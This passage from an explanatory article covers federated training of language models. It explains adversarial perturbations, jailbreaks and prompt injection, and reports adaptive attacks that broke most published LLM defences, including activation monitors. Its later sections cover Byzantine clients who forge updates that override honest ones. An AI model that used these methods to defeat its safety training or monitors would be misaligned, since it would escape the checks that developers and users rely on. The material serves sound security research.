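# Adversarial Perturbations and Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning of Language Models

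## Training a language model across many data holders

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not hand over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, and a coordinator combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). The parties can also be hospitals, companies or laboratories, and *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes them as "devices or entities".

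Two kinds of attacker can make a shared language model fail. In a Byzantine attack, a participant in the training sends false updates to the model. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the text that the finished model receives, made by an attacker who takes no part in the training.

### One federated round

The data holders are the clients and the coordinator is the server. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps in the scheme of McMahan and colleagues.

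1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$, the numbers that determine what the model computes.
2. Each chosen client trains on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest), moves the parameters a small step the opposite way, and repeats this for one or more passes over the data.
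3. Each client sends the server its update, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the old parameters, and begins the next round.

The averaging rule has the name federated averaging, or FedAvg. If $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ the number of training examples on client $k$, and $w^k_{t+1}$ the parameters that client $k$ ends with, then

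$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w^k_{t+1} - w_t .$$

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples therefore get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The formula includes no check that $\Delta_k$ came from honest training and no limit on its size, so a single false update can do great damage.

If each chosen client takes exactly one step using all its data, FedAvg gives the same result as one gradient step on those clients' pooled data. With more local steps the results differ, but training takes less communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one step per round. Averaging depends on the clients starting from the same parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the resulting network performed badly. When the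 two had started from the same parameters and trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone.

Clients' data also differ. One person's messages are not a representative sample of everyone's, and some people type far more than others. Updates from honest clients therefore point in different directions, which makes a dishonest client's update harder to detect.

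### How a language model reads text and learns to behave

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer is a table with one row per token. It replaces each token number with the matching row, a list of numbers called an embedding vector. Later layers do arithmetic on these vectors to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training lowers the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. Typed text already contains these correct answers, which is one reason phone keyboards suited federated learning from the start.

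Text can change only by whole tokens or characters, not by arbitrarily small amounts as vectors can. *Federated Large Language Models*, a survey by Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), notes that this discreteness makes it harder to reconstruct a client's text from its gradients and forces attackers who poison the training to use more elaborate methods. This discreteness also constrains anyone who wants to alter the model's input slightly.

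Developers build a chatbot in stages, which include pre-training and post-training (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*). Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning, a part of post-training, then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions.

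Safety alignment trains a model to decline harmful requests and answer ordinary ones. It has to do both, because a model that declines everything is useless. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports failures to answer ordinary requests as over-refusal, "refusing to respond to benign prompts". The learned tendency to decline lies in the same network that further training adjusts, so anyone who can influence later training can influence that tendency too.

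### Fine-tuning with two small matrices

Most federated work on large language models only fine-tunes a model that someone else has pre-trained, because most clients, as Jiang and colleagues point out, lack the computing resources to train one from scratch, even jointly. Fine-tuning every parameter also takes a lot of memory and communication. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, *FedKRSO* (2026), a paper on more efficient federated fine-tuning, reports that this requires at least 58 GB of memory and the transfer of 14 GB of parameters between client and server in each round. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second at most, and at that speed sending 14 GB would take almost four hours.

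Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. Take one of them, $W$, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and writes the change to it as a product of two thin matrices,

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$ the layer then computes $Wx + BAx$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and $r$ is 8, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The clients need to send only these. The saving has a price, since *FedKRSO* judges that federated LoRA does not yet match full fine-tuning in quality.

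LoRA also complicates the averaging. Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data return $(B_1, A_1)$ and $(B_2, A_2)$. The average of their changes is $\tfrac12(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)$. A server that averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately gets $\tfrac14(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2)$, which contains the products $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$ that neither client trained. If all clients keep the same fixed $A$ and train only $B$, the two results are equal.

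*A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) describes a system that fixes $A$ after some rounds. From then on, clients send only $B$, which is 36% of the LoRA parameters for one small model and 40% for another. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, relates tokens to each other using several matrices, including a query matrix and a value matrix. In *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026), clients train LoRA on both of these matrices but share only the value part, which cut communication by up to 7.8 times. Systems thus differ in what clients upload, and so in which part of the model a malicious client can reach.

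### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Data is not fully private even when it stays with its holder, because each model update contains some information about it. McMahan and colleagues observe that in a simple model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a person typed. Two tools reduce this leakage.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about them. In the classic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server sums the updates.

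Differential privacy limits how far one client's data can change the result. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one client's data, and for any set $O$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta .$$

Federated learning usually achieves differential privacy by clipping each update to a maximum length and adding random noise to the sum. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ mean stronger protection. Xu, in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, calls $\varepsilon = 10$ reasonable and $\varepsilon = 1$ strong, provided that $\delta$ is small. Limiting the size of updates also affects defences against attackers, as does hiding individual updates from the server.

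### Where the attackers stand

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge. The goal might be to ruin the model for everyone or to get one forbidden answer from it. Capability covers what the attacker can manipulate and how much of it. Knowledge ranges from seeing only the model's answers to having all its parameters.

A Byzantine client attacks during training, at step 3, the upload. It can replace $\Delta_k$ with anything in every round, and the server incorporates the result into the model that everyone receives. An attacker using adversarial perturbations acts after the last round, when the parameters are fixed, and controls only a piece of text given to the model.

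The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the problem, several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger on whether to attack, while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. The paper proved that with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if more than two thirds of all the generals are loyal. Computer scientists have since used the word for any component that may behave arbitrarily, whether from malice or from a fault, such as a broken phone that uploads garbage.

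The term "adversarial example" comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for tiny changes to a picture that would raise a network's error, and found some that were too small for a person to see but made the network name the wrong object.

### Who trains this way today

The largest documented use is on phones. Google trains the small language models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard, on what people type. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, state that all its production language models trained on user data use federated learning with differential privacy. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that one Japanese model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available in that time, 8.5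 million contributed.

Google has since put into production a different system, in which phones encrypt training examples and upload them to Google's servers. The servers do the training inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the operator cannot read. Daly and colleagues still count this as federated learning, because they define the term by the clients' control over their data rather than by where the computation happens. A Byzantine attacker can still upload false text from a phone, but can no longer forge an update, because the phone doesn't compute one. The models trained this way have had at most 10 million parameters so far. Training larger models on phones strains the federated system, and Xu and Zhang describe an alternative in which a large model writes artificial typing data and small models trained on the phones help to select the most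 realistic of it.

A second kind of project joins a few institutions. Three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, cannot easily share their data but have signed an agreement to share model weights, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). Carlson's *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026) reports tests with Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split about 2 billion tokens of recent scientific papers three ways, so that they could compare the result with a model trained on all the data in one place. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours over eight federated rounds, compared with 45 hours in one place. The federated run of the largest model was still unfinished in August 2026. The laboratories continued the pre-training of whole models, which few other clients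 have the resources to do.

A medical project follows the usual pattern more closely. In 2026, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four cancer centres to combine LoRA matrices that each centre has trained locally for MedGemma, Google's medical language model. The project aims to match patients to clinical trials, according to NCI's *Federated Learning*.

An attacker's influence and anonymity depend on whether the data holders are phones or institutions. If all hold equal amounts of data, one phone among 6,500 has a weight of about 0.015% in the average, while one laboratory among three has a weight of a third. But the server has little information about any of the phones, and one person may control many of them, whereas the laboratories know each other by name.

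Some projects let anyone help train a model over the internet. *Agora* (2026) reports training an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, and *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model. These projects pool computing power rather than private data, but they too must deal with unvetted contributors.

The developers of the leading models instead gather the data and train on it in their own or rented datacentres. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from the web, partners, users and other AI models, at least 5,000 times as much as the three laboratories used in their test. The internet projects also still use far less computation than the leading models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), written before the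 72-billion-parameter model was finished, estimated that the largest of these projects had used about a thousandth as much as the leading models of the day.

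## Adversarial perturbations of a trained model's input

Let $f$ be the trained model with its parameters fixed, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct output and $L$ the loss. An adversarial perturbation is a change $d$ to the input that makes the loss as large as possible while its size stays within a limit $e$:

$$\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(f(x+d),\, y).$$

If the model gets the changed input $x+d$ wrong, that input is an adversarial example. Attackers rarely find the exact maximum, but any change within the limit that causes the error is enough.

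For images, $\|d\|$ is often the largest change to any pixel. A common limit is 8/255, which allows each colour value to move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states the limit more generally, as a set of perturbations the attacker may choose from. Any claim that a model is robust applies only to that set.

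### Following the gradient uphill

The attacker computes how the loss depends on the input, then changes the input to raise the loss. This calculation requires the model's parameters and uses the same software as training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. The attacker runs the model on $x$, computes the loss, and works back through the network to find the slope of the loss for each input number. Where the slope is positive, the attacker raises that number by $e$, and where it is negative, lowers it by $e$:

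$$d = e \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

A linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding the results. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, each change adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, for a total shift of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a shift from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62% and flips the decision. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03.

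In general, the shift is $e$ times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $e$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for this reason, since they are designed to behave almost linearly to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence that this is not the full explanation. Ordinary inputs and their adversarial versions lay in different linear regions of the networks, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method is still effective, and it made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits when each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by at most 0.25.

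Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one large step, and so can follow the loss where it curves:

1. Start from $x$, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move each input number by a small step $a$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than $e$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
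5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + a \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

The procedure could get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so researchers came to use the method as a standard test for image models.

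### What changes with text

Text changes only by whole tokens or characters, so an attacker can't alter a word slightly, the way one can slightly brighten a pixel. The attacker can still compute the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding vector, but a small step along it almost always ends at a point that matches no token in the vocabulary. The attacker has to use a real token farther away, and the gradient is a poor estimate of how the loss changes over that distance.

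Trying every combination of tokens is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Practical methods use gradients to suggest promising tokens and then test the candidates on the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) state that the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token string. They think gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and recommend searching directly among texts.

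"Small" has no obvious meaning for text either. We could count changed characters, but inserting "not" changes only three and reverses the meaning of a sentence. We could instead require that the meaning stay the same, but then the change to the text may be very large. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a chatbot that blocked a forbidden term in plain English but not when the user drew it as a picture made of characters. Attackers of language models often don't try to make their attacks invisible. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), the attacks mostly exploit how a model handles meaning and context, for example through role-play or instructions hidden in a document.

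Researchers therefore use several different sets of allowed perturbations for text:

| Change to the input | Usual limit | Can a user who only types do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words or characters | Number of edits, with the meaning kept | Yes |
| Adding a string before or after the request | Length of the string | Yes, including with a string that someone else found |
| Moving the embedding vectors | Distance from each original vector, or no limit at all | No, because the attacker must run the model |

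The last row does not apply to an interface that accepts only text, because the user never supplies vectors. Someone who runs the model can supply any vectors, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested how much this helps an attacker. They appended vectors to harmful requests and adjusted the vectors by gradient steps, with no limit on size. They counted a request as broken if the model complied at any point during the search. By that measure, the attack succeeded on every request for nearly all the open models they tested, and the lowest success rate on any model was 99.4%. It also used less computation than fine-tuning a model to remove its safety alignment.

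A model trained to resist one kind of adversarial perturbation may still be vulnerable to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training these models against word swaps or embedding perturbations did not reliably protect them against inserted passages.

### Wrong labels and forbidden answers

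The formula at the start of this section describes an attack on a classifier in which the attacker wants any answer except the correct one, $y$. For example, a spam filter has failed if it lets one spam message through. The change to the input must leave the correct answer the same, so the altered message must still be spam, and a person should still recognize it as spam.

An attack on safety alignment has a different aim. The request $x$ is already harmful, the aligned model would decline it, and the attacker wants a particular kind of response $\hat y$ that complies. Instead of raising the loss on the right answer, the attacker makes the wrong one more likely:

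$$\min_{d \in T(x)} -\log p(\hat y \mid x + d),$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of allowed changes and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call this a targeted attack, in contrast to the untargeted attack on a classifier. In automated attacks $\hat y$ is often just an opening that agrees to help, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

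Success is also harder to measure. A test set contains the correct label for each image, but deciding whether a long response is harmful takes judgment. Researchers usually leave this to another model, which attackers can also fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something from the model that the developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing text where the model will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Prompt injection matters more as models gain the ability to send messages and delete files.

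### What a client's copy is worth

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute any gradient. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Companies that keep their models on their own servers allow only black-box access and can limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones.

Federated learning normally gives every participant white-box access to the model, because clients need the current parameters to train. A single client, however many others take part, can keep its copy, search for adversarial inputs on its own computer with no time limit, and use them later against the finished model. The server can't observe this search. Methods that look for suspicious updates can't detect it either, because the client can follow the protocol throughout training.

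White-box access to one's own copy of the model is of limited use to someone who only wants a forbidden answer, because that person could fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing. The copy becomes dangerous to others when someone uses it to test attacks on them. For example, a hospital employee could adjust the wording of a referral letter until the local model misreads it, then send the letter to another hospital that uses the same model.

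Some systems try to withhold the model's parameters. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, point out that phone apps such as Google's keyboard protect local training with encryption and other measures, so an attacker would have to break the app to get the model. Institutions that train on their own machines don't face this barrier.

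The server can also alter the model after the last round, for instance by giving it more safety training. This helps only if the server keeps the altered model private and lets people use it through a text interface, because clients who receive the new version have white-box access again. Without that access, an attacker has to rely on transfer, which means that inputs built on the old copy still work on the new model.

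Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, analysed this for clients whose models differ because they have trained on different data. Let $w_A$ be the attacker's parameters, $w_V$ the victim's, and $x'$ an adversarial example. If the loss changes at most $c$ times as fast as the parameters, then

$$|L(w_A; x') - L(w_V; x')| \le c\,\|w_A - w_V\|.$$

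When the two models are close, an input that causes a high loss on one must therefore cause a high loss on the other. The inequality doesn't rule out transfer between models that are far apart. In their experiments with image classifiers, attacks succeeded less often as the distance between the models grew, but even when clients had quite different data, undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the adversarial images correctly. Most attacks will therefore probably still work if the server only lightly fine-tunes the model before release.

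Li and colleagues measured how often adversarial images built on one image classifier also fooled another, separately trained one. They counted only images that fooled the attacker's model and that the target had classified correctly before the change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 99.8% of the images built on one federated model also fooled another. Images built on a model trained in one place fooled the federated model 71.9% of the time. On a larger set of photographs, the two rates were 95.6% and 54.0%. An attacker without a copy of the federated model could instead train a substitute on the data of a few malicious clients. With data from 7 of 100 clients, about 80% of the attacks transferred, so hiding the parameters lowered the attacker's success but left it high.

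Neither experiment used language models, and the rates for text could be quite different. Text attacks transfer to some extent. Xhonneux and colleagues cite earlier work in which added strings found on small open models also worked on large proprietary ones. Those small and large models differ from each other far more than a client's copy differs from a lightly altered release. Embedding perturbations don't transfer this way, because an attacker can't enter them through a text interface.

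### Training on adversarial examples

The main defence inside the model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer to each attack. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\| \le e} L(f_w(x+d),\, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. The outer part is ordinary training of the parameters $w$, but on the worst inputs the attack could find. For each batch of examples, the developer constructs the perturbations with projected gradient descent, then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch. The developer has to recompute the attack as the model changes, because old adversarial examples soon stop being the worst ones.

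If the loss were small for every allowed perturbation, no attack within the limit could succeed, but adversarial training achieves this only partly. Mądry and colleagues trained networks that stayed more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits under their strongest white-box attacks, but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also needed much larger networks than ordinary training does.

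Adversarial training also requires running a full attack at every training step, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, centralised adversarial training raised a network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 0.4% to 46.1% but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images from 95.2% to 89.5%. Federated adversarial training divides the extra computation among the clients but introduces other difficulties.

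The computation needed for the inner attack was long the main obstacle to adversarial training of language models. R2D2 searched for strings to add to the input inside the training loop, and needed 2,565 runs of the model to construct one adversarial example. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this search with gradient steps on the embedding vectors, which needed 10 forward and 10 backward runs. One training step on a batch took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, and the whole training needed at least 299 times less computation.

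Their method trains the model to make safe responses to perturbed harmful requests more likely and harmful responses less likely, while keeping normal answers to ordinary requests likely so that it doesn't learn to decline everything. This training helped against attacks that users can type, even though no user can type the perturbations it uses. On one model family, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 and 10% after the new method. Fine-tuning on the same data without perturbations brought no improvement.

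The experiments used only 40 harmful requests and models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They also exposed a problem with earlier tests. The R2D2 model had partly learned to react to the grammar of its training examples, so it refused a harmless request for a story phrased as a command but complied with a harmful request phrased as a polite question.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why embedding perturbations help against typed attacks. They analysed a simplified transformer that receives $N$ solved examples of a linear problem and must solve another. The attacker may change the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. If $e$ is the size of the embedding perturbations in training, the expected error under attack is at most

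$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + e^4}\right) + O(1).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For fixed singular values, a larger $e$ lowers the bound, so training against larger changes to the vectors limits the harm from changes to the input. This upper bound applies to a much simpler system than a real language model and cannot be used to predict how many jailbreaks will fail.

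Fu and Wang also tested Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding-space training on six real models. The table shows attack success for strings found with GCG. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that a judging model preferred to those of an older reference model, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
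| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Every model became safer but less useful, and Mistral's usefulness fell drastically. Fu and Wang's own variant, which keeps the singular values close together, raised Mistral's win rate to 29.1% and Vicuna's to 65.1%, but lowered Llama-3.1's to 29.7%. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that related methods that perturb the model's inner layers need more than 150,000 training examples and can also severely reduce usefulness.

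Other researchers have combined embedding perturbations with some real text attacks during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, MixAT, which improves robustness at about the same running time. It also describes evidence that training against short added strings protects against much longer ones, so the typed version of the defence would require less computation than it first seemed.

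### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and designs an attack around it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long history of image defences that did well in their first tests and then failed against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed in October 2025 that defences for language models had the same weakness.

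"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Its automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next proposals. Some used gradients, some used reinforcement learning, and some used a language model to rewrite the most promising texts. More than 500 people also tried to break defences by hand in an online competition. For most of the defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%.

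Defences that add instructions to the prompt did badly. Two of them let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Training on a collection of known attacks did little better. Against one model trained this way, fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. Adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues instead creates new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues credit it with meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

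Separate detectors that screen the text were somewhat harder to evade. The automated search succeeded against three of them more than 90% of the time and against a fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests where both competed, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Defences that monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text have also failed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reviews attacks that make the model produce a harmful answer while its internal activity looks normal. In one case, three changes to an earlier embedding attack raised its success rate against two released models to 100%. These attacks require access to the model's parameters, which a federated client normally has.

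Results are similar for agents, which are language models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, revealed all their secrets. One defence held through 15,000 attacks. It was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it. The task suited such a filter because a program can search for a known secret far more easily than it can recognise harmful advice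 in any wording.

Stronger models make single attempts less likely to succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's reported results for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. A company can slow down repeated attempts on its own servers by blocking the accounts that make them, but not when a client makes the attempts on its own copy of the model and sends only the one that worked.

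## Byzantine attacks on the training process

Researchers usually assume that up to $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, and that the server is honest but doesn't know which ones. Honest clients train on their own data as instructed. Byzantine clients may send any vector of the right length, choose a new one in every round, and coordinate with each other. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi et al., 2017) also assumes that the attackers know the server's rule for combining updates and see every honest update before they choose their own. Few real attackers have this much power, but a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones and against accidental faults.

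A Byzantine client can attack in two ways. In data poisoning, it corrupts its training data and then trains as instructed, so its update is a gradient computed correctly from the corrupted data. In model poisoning, it builds the harmful update directly, regardless of its data.

### Why the average fails

Suppose the server gives client $k$ the weight $p_k$ and computes $\sum_k p_k \Delta_k$. Client $n$ is Byzantine, and its owner wants the result to be some vector $U$. The client sends

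$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{p_n}\Big(U - \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} p_k \Delta_k\Big).$$

When the server adds up the weighted updates, the attacker's update cancels the honest ones and leaves exactly $U$. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works for any fixed nonzero weights. One attacker can therefore control the result, however many honest clients there are. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would prevent this, but the server would need to know which client is the attacker.

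An example with a single parameter shows the effect. Nine honest clients send the updates 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The attacker wants the average of all ten updates to be −1, so they must add up to −10. The honest updates add up to 9, so the attacker sends −19. The server then changes the parameter by −1 instead of +1.

To hit a target exactly, the attacker must know the sum of the honest updates. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes how a client can estimate this sum from the models that the server sends out. The client takes the last change in the shared model, subtracts its own contribution, and assumes that the other clients will send about the same again. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model needs no estimate and can send an enormous vector.

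### Rules that replace the average

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits what a minority of false updates can do. Four rules recur throughout the research.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the $n$ values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if $n$ is even. In the example, the sorted values are −19, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the median is 1.0. If the attacker sent −19 million instead, the median would still be 1.0.

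The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. The server drops the $f$ lowest and the $f$ highest values and averages the rest. With $f = 1$ it drops −19 and 1.2, and the other eight values average 0.975. The small error arises because the server discards the highest honest value along with the false one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) found that the trimmed mean reaches the best possible error rate, up to minor factors, while the median needs weaker assumptions about the data.

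Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole updates instead of single parameters, then selects one client's update and ignores the others. A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others, but two attackers can defeat it together. Suppose eight honest clients all send 1, one attacker sends −99, and the other sends −10.1, which is approximately the average of all ten values. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server would choose −10.1.

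Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. Each client $i$ gets the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other clients whose updates are closest to that of client $i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score. With nine honest clients and one attacker, each score covers seven neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08 and the update of −19 scores about 2,788, so Krum returns 1.0. The proof that Krum works requires $n > 2f + 2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gives a slightly altered version that needs only $n > 2f$.

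The geometric median is the point $y$ with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\sum_i \|y - \Delta_i\|$. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so an update twice as far away pulls the average twice as hard. The geometric median doesn't square the distances, so every update pulls on it with the same force at any distance. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it gives 1.0 in the example.

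A robust rule can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, because it discards honest updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy. A geometric-median rule reached 84.6% and the coordinate-wise median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it uses one client's update per round. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several low-scoring updates, reached 86.2%.

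### False updates that look honest

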